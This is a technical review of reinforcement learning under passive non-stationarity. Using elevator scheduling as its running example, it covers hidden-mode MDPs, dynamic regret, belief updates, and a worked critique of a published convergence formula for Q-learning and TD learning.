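# Passive non-stationarity in reinforcement learning: learning when the task changes independently of the agent

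## What it means for a task to change regardless of the agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Most of the theory assumes that the rules linking actions to consequences stay the same while the agent learns. When the rules change over time, the problem is non-stationary. The non-stationarity is passive if the agent's actions don't affect how the rules change. For example, weather affects how much power a solar-powered device can collect, and office hours affect when people use a building's elevators, but neither machine influences the weather or the hours.

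Elevator control is an old and useful example. Crites and Barto, in *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a ten-storey building with four cars. Passengers arrive at random on each floor, at an average rate that the simulator resets every five minutes to follow an afternoon rush hour. A moving car's only real decision is whether to stop at the next floor or pass it. The cost is the sum of squared waiting times, which keeps average waits short and penalizes very long individual waits.

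### The elevator as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability p(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the ten-storey building, a state records which buttons are lit and each car's floor and direction. With 18 hall buttons, 40 buttons inside the cars and 18 combinations of floor and direction per car, there are roughly 3 × 10²² states, even ignoring how long each button has been lit.

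A policy π is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. Its value in a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on if it follows π, usually with later rewards discounted:

v_π(s) = E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ], starting in s and following π, with 0 ≤ γ < 1.

When the interaction is split into episodes of H steps, a plain sum of rewards over those steps can replace the discounted sum. In the elevator environment of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of benchmarks modelled on real tasks, the agent makes one decision per second and each episode lasts an hour, so H is 3,600. A finite MDP has at least one optimal policy, meaning one that does at least as well as every other policy from every state. The usual goal is to find such a policy.

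Passenger traffic enters this description through the transition probabilities. The chance that the "down" button on the seventh floor lights up within the next second is part of p(s′|s,a), and it is small at 8:30 a.m. and large at 5:30 p.m. An MDP with fixed probabilities cannot express that change, so a non-stationary MDP gives the probabilities and rewards a time index, pₜ(s′|s,a) and rₜ(s,a). The probabilities and rewards in force at a given time make up the task, written z. *Submodular Function Maximization for Group Elevator Scheduling* (2017) distinguishes up-peak traffic, which starts in the lobby, from down-peak traffic, which ends there, and inter-floor traffic, which runs between the other floors. Lunchtime traffic might be 45% up-peak, 45% down-peak and 10% inter-floor. According to the paper, two of the biggest obstacles to exploiting these patterns are that it is hard to tell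 which one is in force and that they change often.

### What moves the task

Choi, Yeung and Zhang, in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, give two events that might switch an elevator's traffic: an emergency meeting in the administrative office and a tea break for the staff on the tenth floor. The elevator has no hand in either. If the current task is z, the next one follows a probability

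p(z′|z),

in which neither the agent's state nor its action appears. This is passive non-stationarity. In active non-stationarity the next task follows p(z′|s,a,z), so what the agent does now can alter which rules it will face later. Passivity is then the special case in which p(z′|s,a,z) takes the same value for every s and every a. The state has to drop out as well as the action, because states carry traces of earlier actions. A task that responded to the length of the queues would respond, at one remove, to the elevator that let the queues grow.

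The form p(z′|z) also assumes that the next task depends on earlier tasks only through the present one, which passivity does not require. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows the next task to depend on the whole sequence of earlier tasks, and the change is still passive because the agent's actions do not affect it. Task changes that follow a fixed timetable are passive for the same reason.

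The distinction between passive and active non-stationarity comes from *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of work on agents that keep learning as their tasks change. It classifies problems by the driver and scope of non-stationarity. The driver is the cause of the change, and the scope is the list of components that change: states, actions, rewards, transitions, what the agent observes and how. A shift in the elevator's traffic has only the transitions in its scope. If the building's manager decided that waits above a minute should count double, the scope would be the rewards. All of these components could change at once, but Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* that research typically lets only rewards and transitions vary, in steps from one task to the next.

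Khetarpal and colleagues classify the driver of non-stationarity as stationary, passive, active or hybrid. Their formal definition takes a component of the problem, f(i,t), with input i at time t, and measures the gap between its expected values at two times, |E[f(i,t)] − E[f(i,t′)]|. The driver is stationary if there is never a gap, passive if there is a gap that is independent of the action (⊥⊥ a), and active if there is a gap that depends on the action. Hybrid covers problems where independence holds for some actions, times and inputs but not for others. The kernels p(z′|z), for passive change, and p(z′|s,a,z), for active change, express the same contrast more usefully because they specify how the next task arises and show whether the state affects it.

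*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) distinguishes "endogenous" change, which a policy provokes through the strategic responses of others, from "exogenous" change such as seasonal variation. Active change can be less obvious than a strategic response. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which adopts the categories of Khetarpal and colleagues, studies agents whose actions take effect late. If such an agent ignores the actions still waiting to take effect, its surroundings appear to change, though its own earlier choices are the cause. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, survey models that adapt through their record of recent interaction while their parameters stay fixed. They label a problem by what changes, how the change unfolds over time and how well the agent can observe it, but not by the cause, so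 the elevator would be "dynamics/recurring/latent" whether or not it influenced its own traffic.

Khetarpal and colleagues judge that the passive setting describes the clear majority of experiments on continual reinforcement learning, but that the hybrid setting looks most like many real applications. In a real building, for example, people who have waited too long for an elevator may take the stairs next time, so the task probably includes a little active change. Choi and colleagues concede that their independence assumption may not hold for every real task. A simulator can make the assumption true by construction. *Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* (2025) uses button presses recorded at the VU Amsterdam in June 2023 to reconstruct when passengers arrived and where they were going. When a simulator replays such a record, passengers arrive at the same times no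 matter how badly the simulated elevators serve them. Success in that simulator is evidence about passive problems, but it doesn't show that the real building is one.

### Dynamic regret

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a general overview of the field, points out that when the task changes, there may be no single best policy to compare an agent with. For example, idle elevator cars should wait near the lobby in the morning and on the upper floors in the evening. Researchers usually compare the agent with a sequence of policies instead.

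Suppose there are T episodes and the task changes only between them. Let Vₜ(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect in episode t, and let πₜ be the policy the agent actually uses. The dynamic regret is

D(T) = Σₜ [ max_π Vₜ(π) − Vₜ(πₜ) ],

with t running from 1 to T. The comparator plays the best policy for each task as it comes. The older measure, static regret, puts the maximum outside the sum, max_π Σₜ Vₜ(π) − Σₜ Vₜ(πₜ), so that its comparator has to choose one policy and keep it for the whole run.

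Static and dynamic regret can differ widely. Suppose waiting in the lobby earns 10 in a morning episode and 4 in an evening one, and waiting upstairs earns the reverse. If half the episodes are mornings, always waiting in the same place earns 7 per episode on average and no fixed policy does better, while a comparator that switches earns 10. Over T episodes, an agent that always waits in the lobby has a static regret of zero and a dynamic regret of 3T. *Dynamic Regret of Policy Optimization in Non-stationary Environments* (2020) notes that dynamic regret is always at least as large as static regret, and that the two are equal when one policy is optimal in every episode. Some definitions of dynamic regret allow any sequence of policies as the benchmark. *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) uses such a definition and observes that the regret is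 largest when the benchmark is the optimal policy for each episode. Most papers use that benchmark, as does this report.

Theorists consider an algorithm to cope with the change if D(T) grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per episode then shrinks towards zero. This measure is mainly useful for proofs. Crites and Barto could not have computed it, since nobody knows the optimal policy for dispatching elevators, so they compared their systems' waiting times with those of hand-designed controllers. Under down traffic only, passengers waited an average of 14.7 seconds with their better system, 15.1 with the best hand-designed controller, and 21.4 with a controller similar to those in many actual buildings. Their agents had trained for 60,000 simulated hours on a traffic profile that was identical for every rush hour, so the traffic changed in the same way each time. Even so, they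 suspected that telling the agents about the current traffic would improve results.

### Why passivity alone does not make learning possible

The smallest possible example has one state, two actions and one step per episode. In each episode, a fair coin flip determines which action gives a reward of 1, and the other gives 0. The agent acts before it sees the result of the flip. The change is completely passive because p(z′|z), the probability of the next task given the current one, is ½ regardless of what the agent does and what happened before.

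Earlier rounds contain no information about the next one, so any learner chooses the rewarded action with probability ½ and has an expected total reward of T/2. The comparator chooses the rewarded action in every round and receives T. The expected dynamic regret is therefore T/2 for every algorithm.

Telling the agent the exact probabilities would not help, because it has nothing left to learn about them. It lacks the comparator's foresight. The same game looks easy when measured by static regret. The better of the two fixed actions, picked in hindsight, beats the agent by only about √(T/2π). Over 10,000 rounds, that is about 40 rounds, while the dynamic regret is 5,000. The definition given by Khetarpal and colleagues would even class the coin game as stationary, since each action's expected payoff is always ½. The sequence of tasks can therefore be impossible to follow even when the coin's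 probabilities never change.

Choi and colleagues state that learning is impossible if there is no regularity in how the environment changes, and Khetarpal and colleagues explain that arbitrary change offers no consistent signal to learn from. The coin game lacks regularity in the sense that past tasks carry no information about the present one. Suppose instead that the rewarded action usually stays the same and switches with probability 1/100 per round. The agent sees after every round which action was rewarded, so it can choose that action next. Its expected loss is then half a round at the start and one round in a hundred after that, or about 100 rounds in 10,000 instead of 5,000. The regret still grows in proportion to T because the expected number of switches does too. It can grow more slowly only if something limits the switching, so bounds on dynamic regret rest on assumptions about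 how often the world changes and by how much.

There are six main ways to model how the task changes. The task may switch among a small set of recurring tasks according to a Markov chain, or it may stay in each task for a random but lasting period. It may also stay constant for long stretches between sudden changes (piecewise stationarity). Other models limit the speed of change (a Lipschitz bound) or the total amount of change (a variation budget). Finally, the change may follow a pattern regular enough to extrapolate.

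### What passivity does give

Passivity alone does not make learning possible, but one reason to single it out is that it gives regret a clear meaning. Under passive change, the sequence of tasks z₁, z₂, …, z_T has the same distribution under every policy, so one can imagine it drawn before the agent starts. Dynamic regret therefore measures the agent against a comparator that would have faced the same tasks.

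This comparison can mislead badly under active change, when the agent's own behavior changes the task. If an elevator is so slow that most tenants switch to the stairs, the few who still ride it get prompt service, and its controller shows almost no regret against the best policy for the remaining traffic. A better controller would have kept the other tenants riding, but regret doesn't measure that loss because the best policy is evaluated on the same sequence of tasks the agent faced.

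Even when the task changes passively, the agent and the comparator face the same tasks but not necessarily the same states. In *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020), an adversary sets the starting state of each episode without regard to the agent's choices, so the agent and the comparator start each episode in the same state. Without such resets, the definition has to specify which state the comparator is in. Run and Ding evaluate both from the state the agent has reached, so the agent is not penalized for whatever brought it there.

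Passivity also simplifies planning. Suppose for the moment that the agent can see the task and that one task may follow another at any step. The value of acting optimally from state s under task z then satisfies

V(s,z) = max over a of { r_z(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ p_z(s′|s,a) Σ_z′ p(z′|z) V(s′,z′) }.

The action a affects the reward and the transitions between states, but not the task transitions p(z′|z). The agent therefore never has to give up reward now to bring about a better task later, though it may still have to prepare for the next task. For example, it makes sense for an elevator controller to use p(z′|z) to anticipate when people will return from lunch and send an empty car to the lobby just beforehand, even though it cannot influence when lunch ends.

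Passive change also makes it simpler to evaluate a policy from old data. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) presents a method, OPEN, for predicting how well a policy π will perform in future from data that another policy collected. OPEN uses importance sampling, which reweights recorded outcomes by how much more or less likely π was to take the recorded actions. In general it needs this correction twice, once to estimate what π would have earned at the time and again to account for the effect of the recorded actions on the drift. If the change is known to be passive, π's performance follows the same trend whichever policy was running, so the second correction is unnecessary. This simplification matters only when the two policies differ. If π itself collected the data, the weights all equal 1 and the method works the same way for passive and active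 change.

The agent gains most when it can observe the outside process directly and already knows how that process affects everything else. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies problems of this type. In one example, a shop holds x items, orders a more, and faces demand ξ, so its next stock is max(x + a − ξ, 0). Demand is the only unknown, and it does not depend on the orders, so one week of recorded demand is enough to calculate what any ordering policy would have earned that week.

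The agent no longer needs to explore, that is, to take actions just to gain information. It can estimate the demand process from what it has seen and always take the action that looks best. Liang and colleagues prove that the regret of this greedy method over T episodes is at most of the order H² · X · √T up to logarithmic factors, where X is the number of outside states. The bound does not depend on the size of the shop's own state and action sets. In the proof, they consider how the optimal policy would have run on the demand sequence the agent met, which is valid only because demand would have been the same under either policy. In a small simulated test over 250 episodes, the greedy method also had less regret than a version that explored. Regret here is measured against a single fixed policy that can see the current outside state, and the outside process follows a fixed law. The theorem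 therefore covers visible fluctuations under stable rules, which are easier to handle than tasks the agent cannot see.

### What the agent's own behaviour still decides

The result for the shop depends on knowing the transition and reward functions. Liang and colleagues also prove that if either function is unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has some problem on which its regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The same reason applies to passive non-stationarity in general, because although the agent cannot influence how the task changes, its policy still determines which states it visits and which actions it tries, and therefore which changes it can observe.

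In the elevator problem, for example, Crites and Barto point out that the controller cannot observe where people waiting in the hall want to go. It learns their destinations only when a car stops and they press a button inside. If the canteen moves from the third floor to the ninth, the controller can detect the change only through the stops the cars make, so it will be slow to detect changes on floors that its policy rarely serves.

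Suppose action A always gives a reward of ½, while action B gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. An agent that has settled on A sees the same rewards before and after the change, so it can detect the change only by trying B, and each try before the change loses ½. In a stationary problem, an agent can explore less and less as its estimates improve. Here it has to keep checking B, despite having good reason to think B is worse, for as long as B might have improved. Trying B once every n rounds loses about 1/(2n) per round before the change and can delay detection by up to n rounds. The fact that the change happens independently of the agent affects neither the loss nor the delay.

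### Time as a hidden part of the state

We can also think of the task as never changing. Somebody who knew every meeting, tea break and holiday in the building would see one large, fixed set of rules. On this view, the task appears non-stationary only because the agent sees just part of what is happening.

A non-stationary MDP can be written as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the transition and reward rules are fixed but the agent receives only an observation that may reveal part of the state. Khetarpal and colleagues do this by adding time to the state. The full state is ŝ = (s,t), the agent observes only s, and each step increases t by one and draws the next s from pₜ(s′|s,a). Because time is now part of the state, the rules themselves never change. When there are only a few possible tasks, the hidden part of the state can be the task z instead of the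 time. The state is then the pair (z,s), and under passive change the probability of moving to (z′,s′) is p(z′|z) multiplied by p_z(s′|s,a). Khetarpal and colleagues also assert the converse, that any POMDP is a non-stationary MDP, because an observation and its time together always identify one state. That seems right only along a single realised run, since two runs can produce the same observation at the same time from different hidden states.

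The translation does not by itself make the problem easier. Most agents can observe (s,t) in full by counting their own steps, but time never repeats. In one continuing run, the agent meets each enlarged state at most once, so it never gets a second sample to estimate what an action does there. If the agent tries to infer the hidden part from what it has seen, the best action may depend on its entire history, which is why Khetarpal and colleagues call an arbitrarily non-stationary MDP "unwieldy to solve" in its POMDP form.

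The coin game is a simple example of the same point. If the coin is made part of the hidden state, the best policy for the resulting POMDP still earns T/2. This reformulation changes the standard of comparison, so the agent has no regret relative to the best policy limited to the agent's observations, even though it collects the same reward as before.

The POMDP form is useful because the enlarged system has fixed rules and a well-defined long-run behaviour, which convergence proofs can rely on. An agent that models the hidden part can also grow more certain about the whole problem over time, while one that assumes only slow or piecewise change keeps a local view. This requires the hidden part to be small enough to learn and its values to recur, as when an elevator's hidden part is one of three traffic patterns rather than the current second of its working life. Even then, general-purpose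 POMDP methods are a poor choice. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) reports that they can in principle handle tasks that switch by a hidden Markov chain, but are inefficient compared with methods that exploit the separation between task and state.

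## Tasks that switch by a hidden Markov chain

If elevator traffic keeps returning to the same few patterns, an agent can learn each pattern once and reuse it. Choi and colleagues designed the hidden-mode MDP for such problems. They argued that an ordinary learning algorithm has no memory of earlier tasks, so it has to relearn the morning rush whenever it returns. Most earlier work had assumed that the task changes slowly enough for such an algorithm to keep up.

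A hidden-mode MDP has a finite number of modes. Each mode is an ordinary MDP, and all the modes share the same states and actions. The model grew out of five properties that Choi and colleagues saw in real control problems:

1. The environment is always in exactly one of a small number of modes, such as a morning rush, an evening rush and a quiet period.
2. The agent cannot observe the mode and has to infer it from the state transitions it sees.
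3. The mode changes at random and independently of what the agent does, so the change is passive.
4. Changes of mode are infrequent. People on their way to an emergency meeting take a while to arrive, so for some time many passengers get out on the same floor.
5. There are far more states than modes.

The formal model has eight parts: the sets of modes, states and actions, the mode transition probabilities p(m′|m), the state transition probabilities p_m(s′|s,a), the rewards, and the probabilities of each starting mode and starting state. At each step, the agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward with mean r_m(s,a), and moves to s′ with probability p_m(s′|s,a). The mode then changes to m′ with probability p(m′|m), and m′ applies at the next step. The model doesn't require modes to last or states to outnumber modes, though learning is easier when both are true.

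Because the modes follow a Markov chain, the time spent in each mode has a geometric distribution. A mode with a 0.9 chance of continuing at each step lasts ten steps on average, but its most likely duration is one step. Semi-Markov models avoid this oddity.

### What independence saves

Let M be the number of modes, N the number of states and K the number of actions. Written as a general POMDP, the problem has MN hidden states, one for each pair of mode and state. A general method must estimate the probability of moving from each pair to each pair under every action, which takes M²N²K numbers. In the hidden-mode model, that probability is the product p(m′|m) · p_m(s′|s,a), so the model needs only M² numbers for the mode transitions and MN²K for the state transitions.

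Choi and colleagues tested their method on a small traffic problem. Roadworks block one lane of a two-way road, so cars from the left and the right have to share the other lane. At each step, a controller takes one of two actions, letting either the left or the right side pass, and it receives a penalty of 1 if a car is waiting on either side. The eight states record whether cars are waiting on each side and where the stop signal was in the previous step. There are three modes. In the first, cars are waiting on the left with probability 0.3 and on the right with probability 0.1. In the second, these probabilities are swapped, and in the third, both are 0.3. The hidden-mode model of this road has 8² × 3 × 2 + 3² = 393 parameters, while the general POMDP has 3² × 8² × 2 = 1,152.

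Passivity accounts for only part of this difference. If the next mode could depend on the current state and action but were still drawn separately from the next state, the mode probabilities would take M²NK = 144 numbers instead of 9, and the model would have 528 parameters in total. The rest of the difference comes from treating the next mode and the next state separately. When states greatly outnumber modes, the general POMDP has about M times as many parameters as the hidden-mode model, whether or not the change is passive.

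Passive change helps learning more than the parameter count suggests, because every step of experience is evidence about the same nine mode probabilities, whatever the agent was doing. If the mode responded to the agent, each step would be evidence only about how the mode switches after that particular state and action.

### Tracking the mode

An agent that knows the model can keep a belief b, which gives the probability of each mode in light of everything seen so far. After the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, the new belief is

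b′(m′) = Σ_m p(m′|m) p_m(s′|s,a) b(m) / Σ_m p_m(s′|s,a) b(m).

*Solving Hidden-Semi-Markov-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Hadoux, Beynier and Weng, 2014) gives the update in two steps. It first reweights each mode by the probability of the observed transition under that mode, then accounts for a possible switch of mode.

Suppose the road has just two modes and the agent considers them equally likely. A car then appears on the left, which had probability 0.3 in one mode and 0.1 in the other. The probability of the first mode rises to

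0.5 × 0.3 / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.75.

If each mode has a 0.9 chance of staying, the belief for the next step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises it to 0.80, and a third to 0.84. However long the same evidence continued, the belief would stay below about 0.86, because the mode might have just switched. If the mode could never change, the belief would approach 1, and an agent that had settled on the wrong mode would need a lot of evidence to recover.

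The action a appears in the formula only through p_m(s′|s,a). Some actions reveal more about the mode than others, because their results differ more from mode to mode. The update does not use rewards. If the modes differ only in their rewards, the transitions contain no information about the mode, so the agent has to include rewards as evidence.

### Learning the modes from experience

The belief update requires the transition probabilities, which the agent usually has to learn. Learning them is difficult because the agent never sees which mode produced each transition. Choi and colleagues adapted the Baum-Welch algorithm, a standard method for fitting models with hidden states. The algorithm starts with a guess at the parameters, uses it to estimate which mode was active at each time, re-estimates the parameters from those estimates, and repeats.

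For every time t and mode m, the algorithm computes two quantities. The forward quantity α_t(m) is the probability of the states up to time t together with mode m at time t. It follows the recursion

α_{t+1}(m′) = Σ_m α_t(m) p(m′|m) p_m(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).

The backward quantity β_t(m) is the probability of all the later states if the mode at time t is m, and a similar recursion computes it from the end of the data. The probability, in hindsight, that the mode went from m to m′ at time t is then proportional to

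α_t(m) · p(m′|m) · p_m(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t) · β_{t+1}(m′).

Adding these probabilities over time gives the expected number of moves from m to m′. Dividing that number by the expected number of steps spent in m gives the new estimate of p(m′|m). The state transition probabilities come from expected counts in the same way. In the experiments, the algorithm stopped when no parameter changed by more than 0.0001.

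The general version of Baum-Welch for POMDPs takes time proportional to M²N² per step of data, because it considers every pair of hidden states. In the hidden-mode version, the agent can see the state, so the recursion runs over the modes alone and takes about M² multiplications per step, or 9 instead of 576 for the road.

Choi and colleagues ran both versions on data sets of various sizes from the traffic problem, with 20 random seeds, and measured how far the learned transition probabilities were from the true ones. Both did poorly with very little data. As the data grew, the hidden-mode version improved much faster, and it needed far less computing time. It could learn models with several hundred states and a few modes, while the general version did not finish such problems in a reasonable time. The hidden-mode version kept its advantage when modes changed often, though both versions then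 typically needed more data.

This model assumes the agent knows only the number of modes in advance, whereas an earlier model by Dayan and Sejnowski assumed exact knowledge of how the environment changes. But the experiments tested how well the algorithm fits existing data and did not address how an agent should explore to collect it. Baum-Welch can also settle on a local optimum far from the best parameters, so the initial guess matters.

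### Why planning remains hard

Once the agent has a model, it still has to decide what to do. The best action depends on both the state and the belief, and the optimal value satisfies

V(s,b) = max over a of { Σ_m b(m) r_m(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ Σ_m b(m) p_m(s′|s,a) V(s′,b′) },

where b′ is the updated belief after arriving in s′. The belief can take infinitely many values, so the agent cannot simply list them in a table.

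Finding the best plan over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and no known algorithm solves them in polynomial time.

*MOMDPs* (Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues, 2012) proves that hidden-mode MDPs are PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon even when the mode never changes. The paper studies how to protect the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird. Four experts had proposed four models of how the population responds to different measures, and the managers did not know which was right. The correct model is the hidden mode, which stays fixed.

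The proof translates a known hard puzzle into a hidden-mode MDP. In the puzzle, one of n possible worlds is the real one. A player can ask a limited number of questions, each of which gets a random answer consistent with the real world, and wins a prize for identifying that world with certainty. The worlds become modes, the questions become actions and the answers become states, so a fast planner for hidden-mode MDPs would also solve the puzzle quickly. Planning in hidden-mode MDPs is also no harder than planning in general finite-horizon POMDPs, which is PSPACE-complete.

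The player in this puzzle cannot influence which world is real, so any change would be passive. The only difficulty is choosing which questions to ask. Passivity makes the model smaller, but exact planning is still hard in the worst case.

The result applies to finite horizons. Hadoux and colleagues describe infinite-horizon POMDPs as PSPACE-complete as well, but Chadès and colleagues cite a proof that these are undecidable, so no algorithm can solve all of them.

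Planners can run much faster by exploiting the fact that the state is visible and only the mode is hidden. On a version of the finch problem with 81 states and two models, Chadès and colleagues planned four steps ahead in 704 seconds with a general exact method and in 0.59 seconds with a variant that exploits this fact. On a version with two states and four models, which has less visible structure to exploit, planning five steps ahead took 349 seconds with the general method and 107 with the variant. In their later work on planning, Choi and colleagues split the value function of a hidden-mode MDP into components and reported that this cut memory and time by several orders of magnitude. For larger problems, Hadoux and colleagues replace exact planning with a search through simulated futures, but still compute the belief exactly.

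### What a learner that ignores the mode converges to

An agent could avoid all this by pretending that the mode does not exist. Two standard algorithms make this easy to study. Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates the value of a fixed policy. After moving from s to s′ with reward R, it adjusts its estimate by

v(s) ← v(s) + α [ R + γ v(s′) − v(s) ],

where α is a small step size. Q-learning does the same for each pair of state and action, and uses the best available action in s′, so that it learns a good policy as well as its value. It isn't obvious that either algorithm settles down when the task keeps switching.

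Amiri and Magnússon (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, state that both do, and give a formula for the limit. Their model has the same structure as the hidden-mode MDP. Let π(m) be the long-run fraction of time that the chain spends in mode m, and let P_m and r_m be the transition matrix and rewards in mode m under the agent's policy. They define the value of a state as its average over modes drawn with probabilities π(m), and state that it equals

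v = ( I − γ Σ_m π(m) P_m )⁻¹ Σ_m π(m) r_m,

where I is the identity matrix. This is the value in a single stationary problem whose transitions and rewards are averages over the modes.

The theorem for TD learning requires that every mode can be reached from every other mode and, within each mode, every state from every other state. Neither the mode chain nor the state chains may cycle with a fixed period. The step sizes must have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares. For Q-learning, the agent follows a fixed policy while it learns, and every combination of state, action and mode must occur infinitely often. Under these conditions, according to Amiri and Magnússon, TD learning converges with probability one to v, and Q-learning to the optimal values of the averaged problem.

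A small example that meets all the conditions of the theorem shows that this cannot be right in general. An elevator has a morning mode and an evening mode, and the state records where the latest call came from. Each new call comes from the lobby with probability 0.9 in the morning mode and 0.1 in the evening mode. All other calls come from upstairs. After each call, the mode stays the same with probability 0.9. An idle car can park in the lobby, which earns a reward of 1 in the morning mode and 0 in the evening mode, or halfway up the building, which always earns 0.6.

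Each mode is in force half the time, so in the averaged problem parking in the lobby earns 0.5 regardless of the latest call, and the best policy is always to park halfway. But a call from the lobby came from the morning mode with probability 0.9, so the morning mode is now in force with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Parking in the lobby after a lobby call therefore earns 0.82 on average. Q-learning keeps separate estimates for each state, so it will learn to park in the lobby after lobby calls and halfway after upstairs calls. This earns (0.82 + 0.6)/2 = 0.71 per call, instead of the 0.6 from always parking halfway.

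The formula also gives the wrong value for this better policy. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values are:

| | After a lobby call | After an upstairs call |
|---|---|---|
| Formula of Amiri and Magnússon | 5.45 | 5.55 |
| Value by their own definition | 6.89 | 6.99 |
| Limit of TD learning | 7.30 | 6.90 |
| Actual expected reward | 7.54 | 6.66 |

The error is that the proofs treat state and mode as independent. To derive the formula, Amiri and Magnússon argue that the next state depends on the current mode and not on the next one, and they then treat the next state and the next mode as independent. But both depend on the current mode. If modes persist, a call from the lobby and a morning mode on the following step tend to occur together. The convergence proof for TD learning likewise assumes that the current state and the current mode are independent in the long run.

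Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, had already found the correct limit for POMDPs in general. For a hidden-mode problem under a fixed policy, it is the solution of

V(s) = Σ_m P(m|s) [ r_m(s) + γ Σ_s′ p_m(s′|s) V(s′) ].

Here P(m|s) is the long-run fraction of visits to state s during which the mode is m. In the example, P(morning|lobby call) is 0.82, but Amiri and Magnússon's formula uses π(morning) = 0.5 instead.

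Kara and Yüksel (2023), in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments*, prove a more general theorem that doesn't require the environment to be Markov or to start in its long-run state. Q-learning converges if the agent keeps visiting every state-action pair, the average cost and next-state frequencies for each pair converge, and the step size for each pair shrinks in inverse proportion to its number of visits. The limit is the solution of the MDP built from those observed averages. The theorem therefore supports the claim that ignoring the mode leads to a stable answer, though generally not the one Amiri and Magnússon give.

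Averaging the modes by the chain's long-run frequencies is correct if the mode is drawn afresh at every step, because the current state then contains no information about the current mode. It is also correct if the modes differ only in their rewards and the agent's policy depends only on the state. This second case requires passivity, since a mode that responded to the state would be correlated with it. Neither case fits the problems Choi and colleagues had in mind, where modes last for some time and have different transitions.

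Amiri and Magnússon tested their results on a simulated radio link with 11 modulation schemes, 11 frequency bands and four hidden channel conditions. TD learning settled close to the value from their formula. This agreement would be expected if the simulated conditions switched quickly or had similar transitions, so it does not show that the general claim is correct.

### What the learner loses by ignoring the mode

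Even the correct limit of TD learning differs from the expected reward in the table. After a lobby call, TD learning predicts the next call correctly, but it then values the future based on that next call alone, even though the earlier call is still evidence of morning. Singh and colleagues make the same point with an example in which TD learning gives two observations the same value, although only one of them reliably leads to a reward two steps later.

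Singh and colleagues show that when states are hidden, the values Q-learning converges to depend on the policy the agent follows while learning. In an ordinary MDP, Q-learning converges to the same values under any policy that keeps trying every action in every state. With hidden modes, the policy affects how often each state occurs in each mode, and therefore the mixture of modes that each estimate reflects. This happens even when the agent has no influence on the modes.

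In the elevator example, an agent that always knew the mode would earn 0.80 per call, compared with 0.71 for one that looks only at the latest call. An agent that tracks its belief about the mode earns more than 0.71. After a long run of upstairs calls, a single lobby call raises its belief in the morning mode to only about 0.52, so parking halfway is still the better choice. The agent that looks only at the latest call would send the car to the lobby.

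Singh and colleagues prove that the loss from failing to distinguish just two hidden states can be arbitrarily large. The agent's actions move the hidden state in their example, but a passive version is easy to construct. Suppose action A earns R in one mode and −R in the other, action B earns the opposite, and the mode switches with probability 0.99 after every step. With only one visible state, every fixed policy that ignores the past earns 0 on average. An agent that remembers which action would have earned R on the last step, and takes the other one, averages 0.98R per step.

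### Whether the agent can identify the mode

Amiri and Magnússon justify ignoring the mode by arguing that the agent cannot infer it. They prove that for any method of guessing which of m modes is active from past states and actions, there is some problem where the guess is right with probability only 1/m. They conclude that belief-based methods do not apply when the agent starts without a model.

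The proof uses a problem in which the mode is drawn uniformly at random at every step and all modes have the same transition probabilities. The states then contain no information about the mode, so no method can infer it better than chance. But because the transition probabilities are the same, knowing the mode would not help the agent predict the next state. The proof shows that inference fails in some problems, but does not settle whether it works when the modes persist and differ.

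Different hidden models can sometimes produce exactly the same observations. In the simplest case, two models differ only in the labels of their modes, which does not affect any decision. A guarantee that an agent can learn the modes requires conditions that rule out the more serious cases.

### Regret when a bandit's regime switches

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Regime Switching Bandits*, give such conditions for a simpler problem, a version of the multi-armed bandit. In a multi-armed bandit, the agent repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, and receives a random reward each time, and there is only one visible state. In their version, a hidden Markov chain of regimes determines the average reward of every arm. The agent knows the number of regimes, but not their rewards or how they switch, and its choices do not affect the regime. Because the visible state never changes,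 the agent can learn about the regime only from the rewards.

Dynamic regret is of little use as a measure here because, as in the coin game with occasional switches, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Zhou and colleagues therefore use a comparator that knows all the probabilities but has to infer the regime from past rewards, as the agent does. If ρ* is the best long-run average reward that such a comparator can achieve, the regret is

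R(T) = Tρ* − Σₜ Rₜ,

where Rₜ is the agent's reward in round t. They prove that their algorithm keeps this regret to at most the order of T^(2/3) √(log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero even though the regime never stops switching.

The algorithm alternates between exploring and exploiting. When it explores, it picks arms at random and estimates the model from statistics of three consecutive rounds. Zhou and colleagues chose this estimator over maximum likelihood, the principle behind Baum-Welch, because it has proven error bounds for finite data. When the algorithm exploits, it picks the most favourable model compatible with its estimates and follows the best belief-based policy for that model.

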